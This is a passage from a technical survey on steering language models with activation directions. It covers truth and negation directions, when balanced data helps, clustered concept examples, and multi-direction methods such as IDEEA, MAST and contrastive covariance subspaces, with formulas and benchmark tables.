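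The clusters don't always match the senses in a dictionary. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), clustering separated "newspaper" as an organisation from "newspaper" as a physical object, but split examples about the newspaper's content between the two. For "magazine", the three senses related to publishing were clearly separate from the storage sense. The best settings also produced more clusters than the expected number of senses.

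Truth may also have subtypes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones. The domain-specific directions worked better for steering, though general probes could detect truth across many domains. One explanation it offers is that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

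*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared a single direction with a full linear probe on mixed material in a small Qwen model. The score is the probability that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On one set of facts, the single direction scored 0.792 and the probe 0.854. Adding TruthfulQA lowered the single direction's score to 0.638, but the probe's only to 0.841. The direction was a principal component of the paired differences, so a difference in means might do better or worse.

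Research on refusal also reports more than one direction, and *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adapts definitions from that work to truth.

### Truth and negation

The best evidence for a second variable that flips a concept comes from statements with and without "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used statements on six topics, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" (false), together with their negations, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" (true). They call the difference between affirmative and negated statements polarity, and model the activation at the end of a statement as

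a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the mean for statements with that topic and polarity, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

The difference in means then depends on which statements the researcher averages:

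| Statements used | True mean minus false mean |
|---|---|
| Affirmative only | 2(t_G + t_P) |
| Negated only | 2(t_G − t_P) |
| Both, in equal numbers | 2t_G |

In Llama 3 8B at layer 12, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with a score of 0.98. t_P scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found a similar structure in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

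Averaging works here if the data include both kinds of statement. A difference in means from balanced data classified 92.2% of statements on unseen topics correctly, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 93.9% for a method that used the polarity of each statement. On lies that the model told in role-playing scenarios, the difference in means reached 90.5% and logistic regression 79%.

A principal component can fail on the same data. Vicidomini computed the main component of the true–false differences across affirmative and negated statements, and its cosine was 0.959 with t_P but only 0.157 with t_G. A principal component ignores the sign of each difference, so differences that point in opposite directions don't cancel, and the component points mostly along the longer of the two vectors. In the same model, a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative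 statements but 0.079 on negated ones.

The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so t_P encodes whether the statement would be true without the word "not". The model could have two ordinary linear features, one for the truth of the whole statement and one for whether Paris and France belong together, so it may be misleading to say that the encoding of truth flips. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already suggested a feature like the second, called "close association". In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones.

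This interpretation also fits how the directions change with depth. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is

(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

The two directions are therefore closer to opposite when t_P is longer than t_G, perpendicular when the lengths are equal, and closer to aligned when t_G is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence across the layers of Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements for one kind of statement was opposite to the direction for the other kind. The two directions then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

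Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two components at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%, which implies a cosine of about −0.58. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, and a probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how it represents truth.

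Model capability seems to matter as well. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But the study used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, where the transition was still under way, so a later layer might have given a better result.

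A model may not use a truth direction even if that direction works for both affirmative and negated statements. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from the activations of six base models, but several of the models gave answers that did not reflect it. Training the models further to be assistants corrected those answers.

Negation has a fairly consistent direction. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared activations at the end of prompts with and without negation. At layer 22, the individual activation differences had an average cosine of 0.853 with their mean. Subtracting this mean from the activations of negated prompts restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. So a single mean can represent a second variable such as negation well, even when the concept it affects needs balanced data.

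### When balancing helps and when it doesn't

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether balanced data produce better steering vectors. They added a difference in means to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled statements with altered activations as confidently as genuine ones from the other class.

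| Statements used for the vector | Llama 2 13B, false to true | Llama 2 13B, true to false | Llama 2 70B, false to true | Llama 2 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City locations and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

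Adding negations improved the vector from city locations in both models. Adding "smaller than" statements made the vector from "larger than" statements much weaker in the 13-billion-parameter model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark because the combined data gave more accurate probes. Cancellation could explain the weaker vector, since the two kinds of statement separate in opposite directions in that model and their combined mean difference should be short. A short vector would weaken steering, which depends on length as well as direction, but not their probes, which depend only on direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of statement share a direction, and combining them made little difference.

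Balancing also works only for variables the researcher has thought of. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the probe ranked non-factual answers above factual ones.

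They then trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, which should have removed this effect. The new probe still reversed during role-play conversations, such as one about the model's own consciousness, but only on questions related to the conversation. It still worked on general science questions. A vector that works at the start of a conversation may therefore have a different effect later, and Lampinen and colleagues found such changes when they steered the model.

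### Faulty example pairs

Some clusters come from the way researchers write their examples. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied rank-1 steering, which adds one fixed vector, for 20 concepts in three models. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair asking for the behaviour and the other asking for its absence. Applying each pair to 100 questions gave 500 differences, and their mean was the steering vector.

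To find misaligned pairs, Robertson and colleagues averaged the differences for each instruction pair over the 100 questions and compared the five averages by cosine similarity. They kept only the largest group of pairs whose similarities were all above 0.7.

The clearest success was for "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, where two of the five pairs differed from the others at most layers. The vector without those two did better in 67% of comparisons at the same layer and strength. On average, leaving them out improved the steering score by 0.76 points out of 100 and coherence by 3.80.

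For the same concept in Gemma 3 27B, the method picked out two different pairs, and removing them made steering worse by 1.34 points. Robertson and colleagues think the larger model could handle the unusual pairs, so removing them only lost useful variety. They therefore recommend a small steering test before leaving out any pairs. Only 6 of the 60 combinations of model and concept passed this test, and the gains in the other five were at most 1.6 points. In a separate test on eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, removing the least consistent pair lowered the average score by 0.7. A pair that disagrees with the rest may be faulty or may represent a real subtype.

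On average, the question alone accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instruction pair alone for 16%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 42%. The directions for "humorous" and "sycophantic" varied with the question in all three models, which suggests real differences between contexts rather than careless writing.

Robertson and colleagues summarise this with a ratio they call granularity:

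granularity = average cosine between differences for the same question / average cosine between all differences

A high ratio means the direction changes from question to question. Across models and concepts, a higher ratio went with worse steering (Spearman correlation −0.46). But a low ratio doesn't guarantee a single cluster. Two differences for the same question always come from different instruction pairs, while two differences for different questions come from the same instruction pair a fifth of the time. The ratio can therefore fall below 1 when the instruction pairs give different directions. "Hallucinating", the concept with the clearest split between instruction pairs, had the lowest ratio in both Gemma models.

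A few very long differences can also distort the mean. In Gemma 3 27B, scaling every difference to length one before averaging improved results for 12 of the 20 concepts. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for a concept in which a few differences were about ten times as long as the others.

### Telling clusters from a broad blob

A low average cosine similarity doesn't show whether examples form clusters. Suppose five instruction pairs split into a group of three and a group of two, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them. The ten similarities average 0.42, the same as for five pairs that form no groups and have a similarity of 0.42 between any two. Braun's measurements of cancellation in steering vectors can't distinguish these cases, but the full similarity matrix can, because the first case produces two blocks of high values.

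With only five averages, blocks can appear by chance. Robertson and colleagues look for blocks that persist across many layers, but neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so they are not independent evidence. A better check is to split the questions in half and see whether the same blocks appear in both halves.

Many clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not any exist, so their results can mislead. The most common one, k-means, places k centres, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps. With k = 2, it splits a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 down the middle and places centres at −0.80 and 0.80. This reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by 64%, which could be mistaken for evidence of two clusters. For the two positive groups at −3 and 3, the reduction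 is 90%.

Repeating the clustering on random subsets of the examples can expose some false clusters, because k-means will split a round blob in a different place each time. However, it will split a long, narrow blob across the long axis every time, so stable clusters are not necessarily separate.

A mixture model provides a comparison with the alternative of no clusters. It describes the density of examples as a weighted sum of k Gaussians:

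p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + wₖN(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

The researcher fits the model for several values of k on part of the data and calculates the average log density of the remaining examples. A larger k can always fit the first part at least as well, but extra Gaussians improve the fit to the held-out examples only if they capture real structure. For the two positive groups, the average log density is about 0.46 higher with two Gaussians than with one, so 100 held-out examples are about e⁴⁶ times as likely under the model with two.

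But this test only rejects a single Gaussian. Several Gaussians also fit a ring better than one does, although a ring has no separate groups, so the researcher still has to check for gaps between the components. The test also works only in far fewer dimensions than a language model's activations have. In 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix of one Gaussian has about 8.4 million free values, too many to estimate from 500 examples. Reducing the activations to a few principal components makes the fit possible, but may remove the direction that separates the groups.

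Real clusters may have nothing to do with the concept. When Marks and Tegmark used activations from the last word of each statement instead of the full stop after it, they sometimes found clusters of statements ending in "China", whether true or false. Clustering the differences between activations within matched pairs avoids some of these groups.

If the suspected groups have labels, computing a vector from one group and applying it to another is a more direct test. Vicidomini's score of 0.079 on negated statements is much stronger evidence than a visible gap in a plot, because it shows that a vector from one group gives the wrong answer on the other.

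## Several centroids, regions and subspaces in place of one mean

A difference-in-means vector with a threshold divides activation space along a flat boundary. Two separate groups of examples cannot be on the same side of that boundary unless everything between them is too. Researchers have tried using a curved boundary, computing a separate mean for each group, and removing unwanted parts from the single mean.

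### Regions with a curved boundary

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2017 to explain image classifiers. To apply the method, a researcher collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images for comparison, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights w are the concept activation vector. For an image with activation h, the sensitivity of a class to the concept is

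S(h) = w · ∇f(h)

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can separate its classes with flat boundaries even when no flat boundary separates a concept's examples from the rest. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line separates any two of these animals. But the two striped animals are at opposite corners, as are the two unstriped ones, so both groups have the same mean, (0, 0), and no line puts more than three of the four animals on the correct side.

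Their method relies on a weaker assumption, which they call smoothness. It requires a region where the concept is mostly present and another where it is mostly absent, with nearby activations in dense parts of the space belonging to the same region. To find the regions, they define a concept density:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over positive examples p − average of κ(h, q) over negative examples q

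Here κ is a kernel, a function whose value is larger when two points are closer together. With κ(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²), the density is 0.48 at the tigers and zebras, −0.48 at the lions and cows, and 0 at the centre, where both class means lie.

Computing the density requires comparing h with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar instead train a support vector classifier, which uses the same kind of kernel but keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region is where this classifier predicts the concept. TCAR, their replacement for TCAV, is the share of a class's activations that fall in this region.

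They tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. On new examples, the kernel classifier was much more accurate than a linear one, especially in the deepest layers. They attribute the larger advantage there to those layers having fewer dimensions, since a flat boundary separates examples more easily when there are many dimensions. For example, if the four animals were at the corners of a tetrahedron instead of a square, a plane could separate the striped ones from the others. The kernel classifier's advantage might therefore be smaller in language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

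The next table shows each score's correlation with the share of a class's examples that humans labeled as having the concept.

| Network | TCAR (regions) | TCAV (vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR estimates that share directly, while TCAV measures whether moving along the concept vector would raise the class score. A network could represent wing colour accurately without using it to identify a crow.

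In their main application, Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer had learned the grades doctors use. Their classifiers recognised the grades in the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. But the classifiers used a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, so this example didn't need curved regions.

Vectors and regions both depend on which random comparison examples the researcher draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept examples fixed and proved that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. For a difference in means, this follows from averaging N independent activations. Regions stabilized in a broadly similar way.

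The TCAV score can be unstable even when the vector is stable. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so when an image's true sensitivity is zero, a tiny random error determines the sign of the estimate. Averaging the score over s independent runs divides its variance by s.

### A direction for each pair of clusters

A region can classify an activation, but steering also requires a direction to move it in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, compute several directions by averaging within clusters. They work with attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention component, each of which produces its own short vector. For each head, the method has four steps:

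1. Record the head's activations for positive and negative examples, and use k-means to split each class into the same number of clusters, from two to six.
2. Pair every negative cluster with a different positive one. Each pair gives a direction, the positive centroid minus the negative one.
3. Try all possible pairings and keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with each other.
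4. For each token, choose one of these directions and add it to the head's activation.

Wang and colleagues steer only the heads where a linear probe predicts the concept best. They offer two rules for the last step. The nearest-cluster rule finds the centroid closest to the activation and uses the direction of its pair. The min-perp rule uses the direction with the smallest part perpendicular to the activation, which is meant to preserve the activation's original meaning. (As written, this rule would also accept a direction exactly opposite to the activation.)

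In the earlier example, the two positive groups are at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the negative examples are around (0, 0). K-means has to split the negative group too, perhaps into halves with centroids at (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0). Pairing each half with the positive group on its own side gives the directions (−2.2, 1) and (2.2, 1), with cosine similarity −0.66. The crossed pairing gives a lower similarity, −0.87, so the method uses the first pairing. Adding the full vector (2.2, 1) to a negative example at (0.5, 0) moves it to (2.7, 1), close to the positive group at (3, 1). The ordinary difference in means would move it to (0.5, 1), far from both positive groups.

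Wang and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA, using a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness. The table compares the min-perp rule with a single mean difference at selected heads, a single mean difference at one layer, and spectral editing, which projects every activation onto the same learned subspaces.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference, heads | Mean difference, layer | Spectral editing | IDEEA, min-perp |
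|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

The average gains over the unsteered model were 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for nearest-cluster, 17.4% for spectral editing and 16.2% for the mean difference at heads. However, the smallest Gemma model, whose score doubled, accounts for half of min-perp's average gain. Without that model, the average gains are about 20% for min-perp, 21% for spectral editing and 6% for the mean difference at heads.

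On other tasks, all tested in Llama 3 8B, the better rule depended on the task. Min-perp turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 50.6% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the mean difference at heads. Min-perp produced safe responses to toxic prompts 78.9% of the time, no better than the mean difference at heads (79.1%), while nearest-cluster reached 84.7%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers include confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction pushes the model towards refusals. Their figures for Llama 2 only partly support this. Applying the single mean difference at attention heads reduced refusals from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, while uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1%, so refusals can't explain the increase. Min-perp did reduce refusals much further, to 8.1%.

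The ablations suggest that more flexibility can make steering worse. One variant dropped the pairing and subtracted the nearest negative centroid from the nearest positive one. It scored below nearest-cluster on all six models, by 0.033 on average. Letting each head choose its own numbers of positive and negative clusters lowered the score by a further 0.041. The pairing rule favours directions that agree, which keeps the method closer to a single direction. This seems to help, although the original aim was to let directions differ.

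The gains also don't prove that the concept has distinct clusters, because a locally chosen direction could help even if the activations formed one broad cloud. Wang and colleagues show plots with several groups of positive activations, but for most of these plots they selected heads where clustering brought the steered activations much closer to the positive ones than a single direction did.

### Real examples instead of averages

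Averaging within a cluster still shortens the vector if the examples disagree. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, avoid some of this by using medoids, which are real examples from the middle of each cluster. The medoid is the example i that minimises

the sum over j in the cluster of ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²

where each c is an activation. Because this sum grows with the squared distance from the cluster's mean, the medoid is the real example closest to the mean.

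Chen and colleagues applied this to two models that answer questions about images, on four tasks: spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. They used 128 training questions per task and recorded two vectors for each question. The context vector is the activation at the end of the question. The difference vector is the average activation over a correct answer minus the average over an incorrect one.

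The method divides each task's contexts into five clusters and stores the context and difference of each cluster's medoid, for 20 medoids in total. For a new question, it finds the three medoids with the most similar contexts and adds a weighted average of their differences. Before averaging, it blends each difference with a smoothed version based on the cluster's mean and main directions of variation, so it still relies partly on cluster means.

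A medoid's difference has the full length of a real example, but it also keeps all of that example's noise. Suppose the differences in a cluster have similar lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.25 with each other. A single difference is typically about 60 degrees from the cluster's true mean, while the average of 26 differences, roughly the number in one of these clusters, is only about 19 degrees from it. The medoid rule doesn't reduce this noise because it selects examples by their contexts, and an example with a typical context can have an unusual difference.

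The five medoid differences were nearly perpendicular for distance and depth, with average cosine similarities of 0.030 and 0.055. The averages were higher for relations (0.223) and counting (0.356). The mean of five perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 45% as long as each vector, so a single mean would be less than half as long as the individual differences for distance and depth.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the clusters need different directions. But noise can make single differences nearly perpendicular even when there are no clusters. Those in Braun's worst-steering datasets were also nearly perpendicular. Comparing the clusters' mean differences would be a better test.

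The table shows accuracy (%) in LLaVA-v1.5, the model that gained more.

| Method | Relations | Counting | Distance | Depth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.62 | 47.46 | 23.33 | 73.33 | 50.94 |
| Single mean difference | 56.15 | 46.67 | 22.92 | 73.12 | 49.72 |
| Random vector of matching length | 59.42 | 49.52 | 27.08 | 73.33 | 52.34 |
| MAST | 79.04 | 53.81 | 39.58 | 99.58 | 68.00 |

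In Qwen2-VL, the average rose from 77.40% to 80.84%, while the single mean difference gave 77.39%. On a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the image, MAST raised accuracy by 0.66 to 1.07 points.

The single mean in this comparison pools all four tasks, so one mean per task would be a stronger baseline. The very large gain on depth might come from improvements in the form of the answer as well as in the model's judgement. Each difference contains everything that distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one, which may include its format or option letter, and Chen and colleagues mark an answer as correct only if it matches the right option letter.

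They also tried computing the differences from instructions to use or ignore the image, with no answers attached. Steering with these differences lowered average accuracy on validation questions from 47.30% to 22.01%. They caution that other instructions might work better, but the method's success depends on how the researcher constructs the differences.

In the ablations, removing the smoothed version of each difference lowered the average score by only 0.33 points. Replacing the many medoids with one lowered it to 39.54%, below the 47.35% for the mean difference at the same default strength. Choosing among several medoids therefore matters far more than using a real example, and a single real example can be worse than a mean. The ablations did not test cluster means with the same routing, so they don't show whether medoids have any advantage over them.

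### A subspace that filters the mean

A mean can also point in the wrong direction because the examples share something besides the concept, such as a topic or writing style. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove this by comparing the target concept with many other concepts. They first average the class means of all the concepts to get a grand mean, μ_G. For each class c, they then compute the scatter matrix

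S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the class

For any direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of the class from the grand mean along that direction. It is large if the examples vary widely along w or if the class mean is far from the grand mean along it. For a target class t, the method computes

A = S_t − r × average of S_c over the other classes

where r sets the penalty for variation in the other classes. The k leading eigenvectors of A, the columns of a matrix W, span the subspace where the target scores highest relative to that penalty. The steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in this subspace:

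v = WWᵀ(μ_t − μ_G)

Take a case with two dimensions, where the first coordinate represents the concept and the second the topic. Let the target's displacement be (1, 1), with a variance of 0.2 within the target class along each axis. Let the other classes have an average scatter of 0.2 along the concept axis and 5 along the topic axis. With r = 1, this gives

A = [1, 1; 1, −3.8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.2). Projecting the displacement onto it gives about (1.15, 0.23), so the angle between the steering vector and the concept axis falls from 45 degrees to 11.

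This doesn't solve the problem of clusters, because a projection can remove parts of a mean but can't recover what averaging has cancelled. If the positive groups are again at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the only other class is centred at (0, 0), the displacement is (0, 0.5). With k = 1, the method keeps only the horizontal axis, along which the positive examples vary most. The displacement has no horizontal part, so the steering vector is zero. With k = 2, the method keeps both axes and leaves the displacement unchanged.

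Xenos and colleagues tested three models on TruthfulQA, emotions, personality traits and AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts. Their method beat all six steering baselines in all 12 combinations of model and task. Here are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
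| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Across the three models, the tuned method scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher on AxBench than the mean difference. Tuning k and r for each concept accounted for 0.14 to 0.19 points of this gain. The fixed setting still beat every baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations. Prompting remained better on AxBench in all three models. In a separate study, 23 human raters ranked five methods on AxBench in the same order as the language model that scored the main results.

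These TruthfulQA scores are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured 58.5% for the unsteered Gemma 2 9B, against 79.5% here.

About half of the improvement on AxBench came from measuring the target against the grand mean. Xenos and colleagues found that applying the projection to that displacement added 0.17 to 0.19 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.36 points when they applied it to an ordinary mean difference. Five to ten additional concepts provided most of the benefit of including other classes, and scores declined slightly as the number of concepts rose from 20 to 50.

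The strongest evidence that the projection removes confounds comes from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately took about 90% of the training examples for ten AxBench concepts from one topic. The projection reduced the steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. It also reduced the drop in score, relative to training with balanced topics, from 46% to 12%. Without topic labels, the method scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 from removing the known topic direction.

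### The cost of extra directions

Splitting the examples into clusters leaves fewer for each mean. Suppose there are n examples in K equal clusters, V is the total variance within each cluster, and B is the squared distance from a cluster's true centre to the overall centre. Using the overall mean to estimate the cluster's centre gives an expected squared error of about B + V/n. The cluster's own mean gives KV/n, because it uses only n/K examples. Splitting therefore helps only if

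B > (K − 1)V/n

With five clusters and a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the cluster's centre must be more than about 11 from the overall centre if there are 128 examples, or about 6 if there are 500. Both distances are small compared with the typical distance of 64 between an example and its cluster's centre, but the calculation assumes the researcher already knows which examples belong together.

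The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, and the best number can differ between tasks. Chen and colleagues tried several values on validation questions in LLaVA:

| Clusters per task | Average | Distance | Depth | Counting | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.89 | 10.00 | 44.17 | 38.61 | 50.77 |
| 2 | 51.06 | 18.33 | 90.83 | 44.30 | 50.77 |
| 5 | 67.72 | 43.33 | 98.33 | 50.00 | 79.23 |
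| 16 | 72.53 | 33.33 | 100.00 | 61.39 | 95.38 |
| 64 | 72.88 | 20.83 | 99.17 | 71.52 | 100.00 |

They chose five clusters because accuracy on distance fell with more, even though average accuracy was higher with 16 or more. With 64 clusters for 128 examples, the method is close to looking up the most similar training question and reusing its difference. The first row exaggerates the harm of having few clusters because, with one medoid per task and three medoids used for each question, at least two of the three must come from the wrong task.

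In IDEEA, the best number of clusters ranged from two to six across models. IDEEA and MAST both add little computation. MAST took about four seconds to build its clusters and less than a megabyte to store them, but it needed a task label for every training example.

Routing adds another source of error. If five directions are perpendicular and equally long, their mean has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each of them. A single chosen direction has a similarity of 1 if it is the right one and 0 if it isn't, so choosing gives a higher average similarity than using the mean if the choice is right more than 45% of the time. In LLaVA, the nearest medoid came from the right task for 76.69% of questions.

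A wrong choice can also lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues built an extension that uses a probe to guess the task, then emphasises the directions that worked best for that task on validation questions. This raised average accuracy from 68.00% to 76.09%, but accuracy on depth questions fell from 99.58% to 90.42%. On average, the probe gave depth questions a 49.62% probability of being about distance. When the researchers applied the distance settings to every depth question, accuracy fell to 12.08%.

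Several directions are also harder to interpret than one. With a single vector, a researcher can compare how strongly two inputs express a concept by projecting both activations onto it. If the inputs use different directions, their projections are not on a common scale. IDEEA's best min-perp setting for Llama 2 uses five directions at each of 64 heads, or 320 vectors, and MAST builds a new vector for every question. Neither method guarantees that a cluster corresponds to a subtype a person would recognise.
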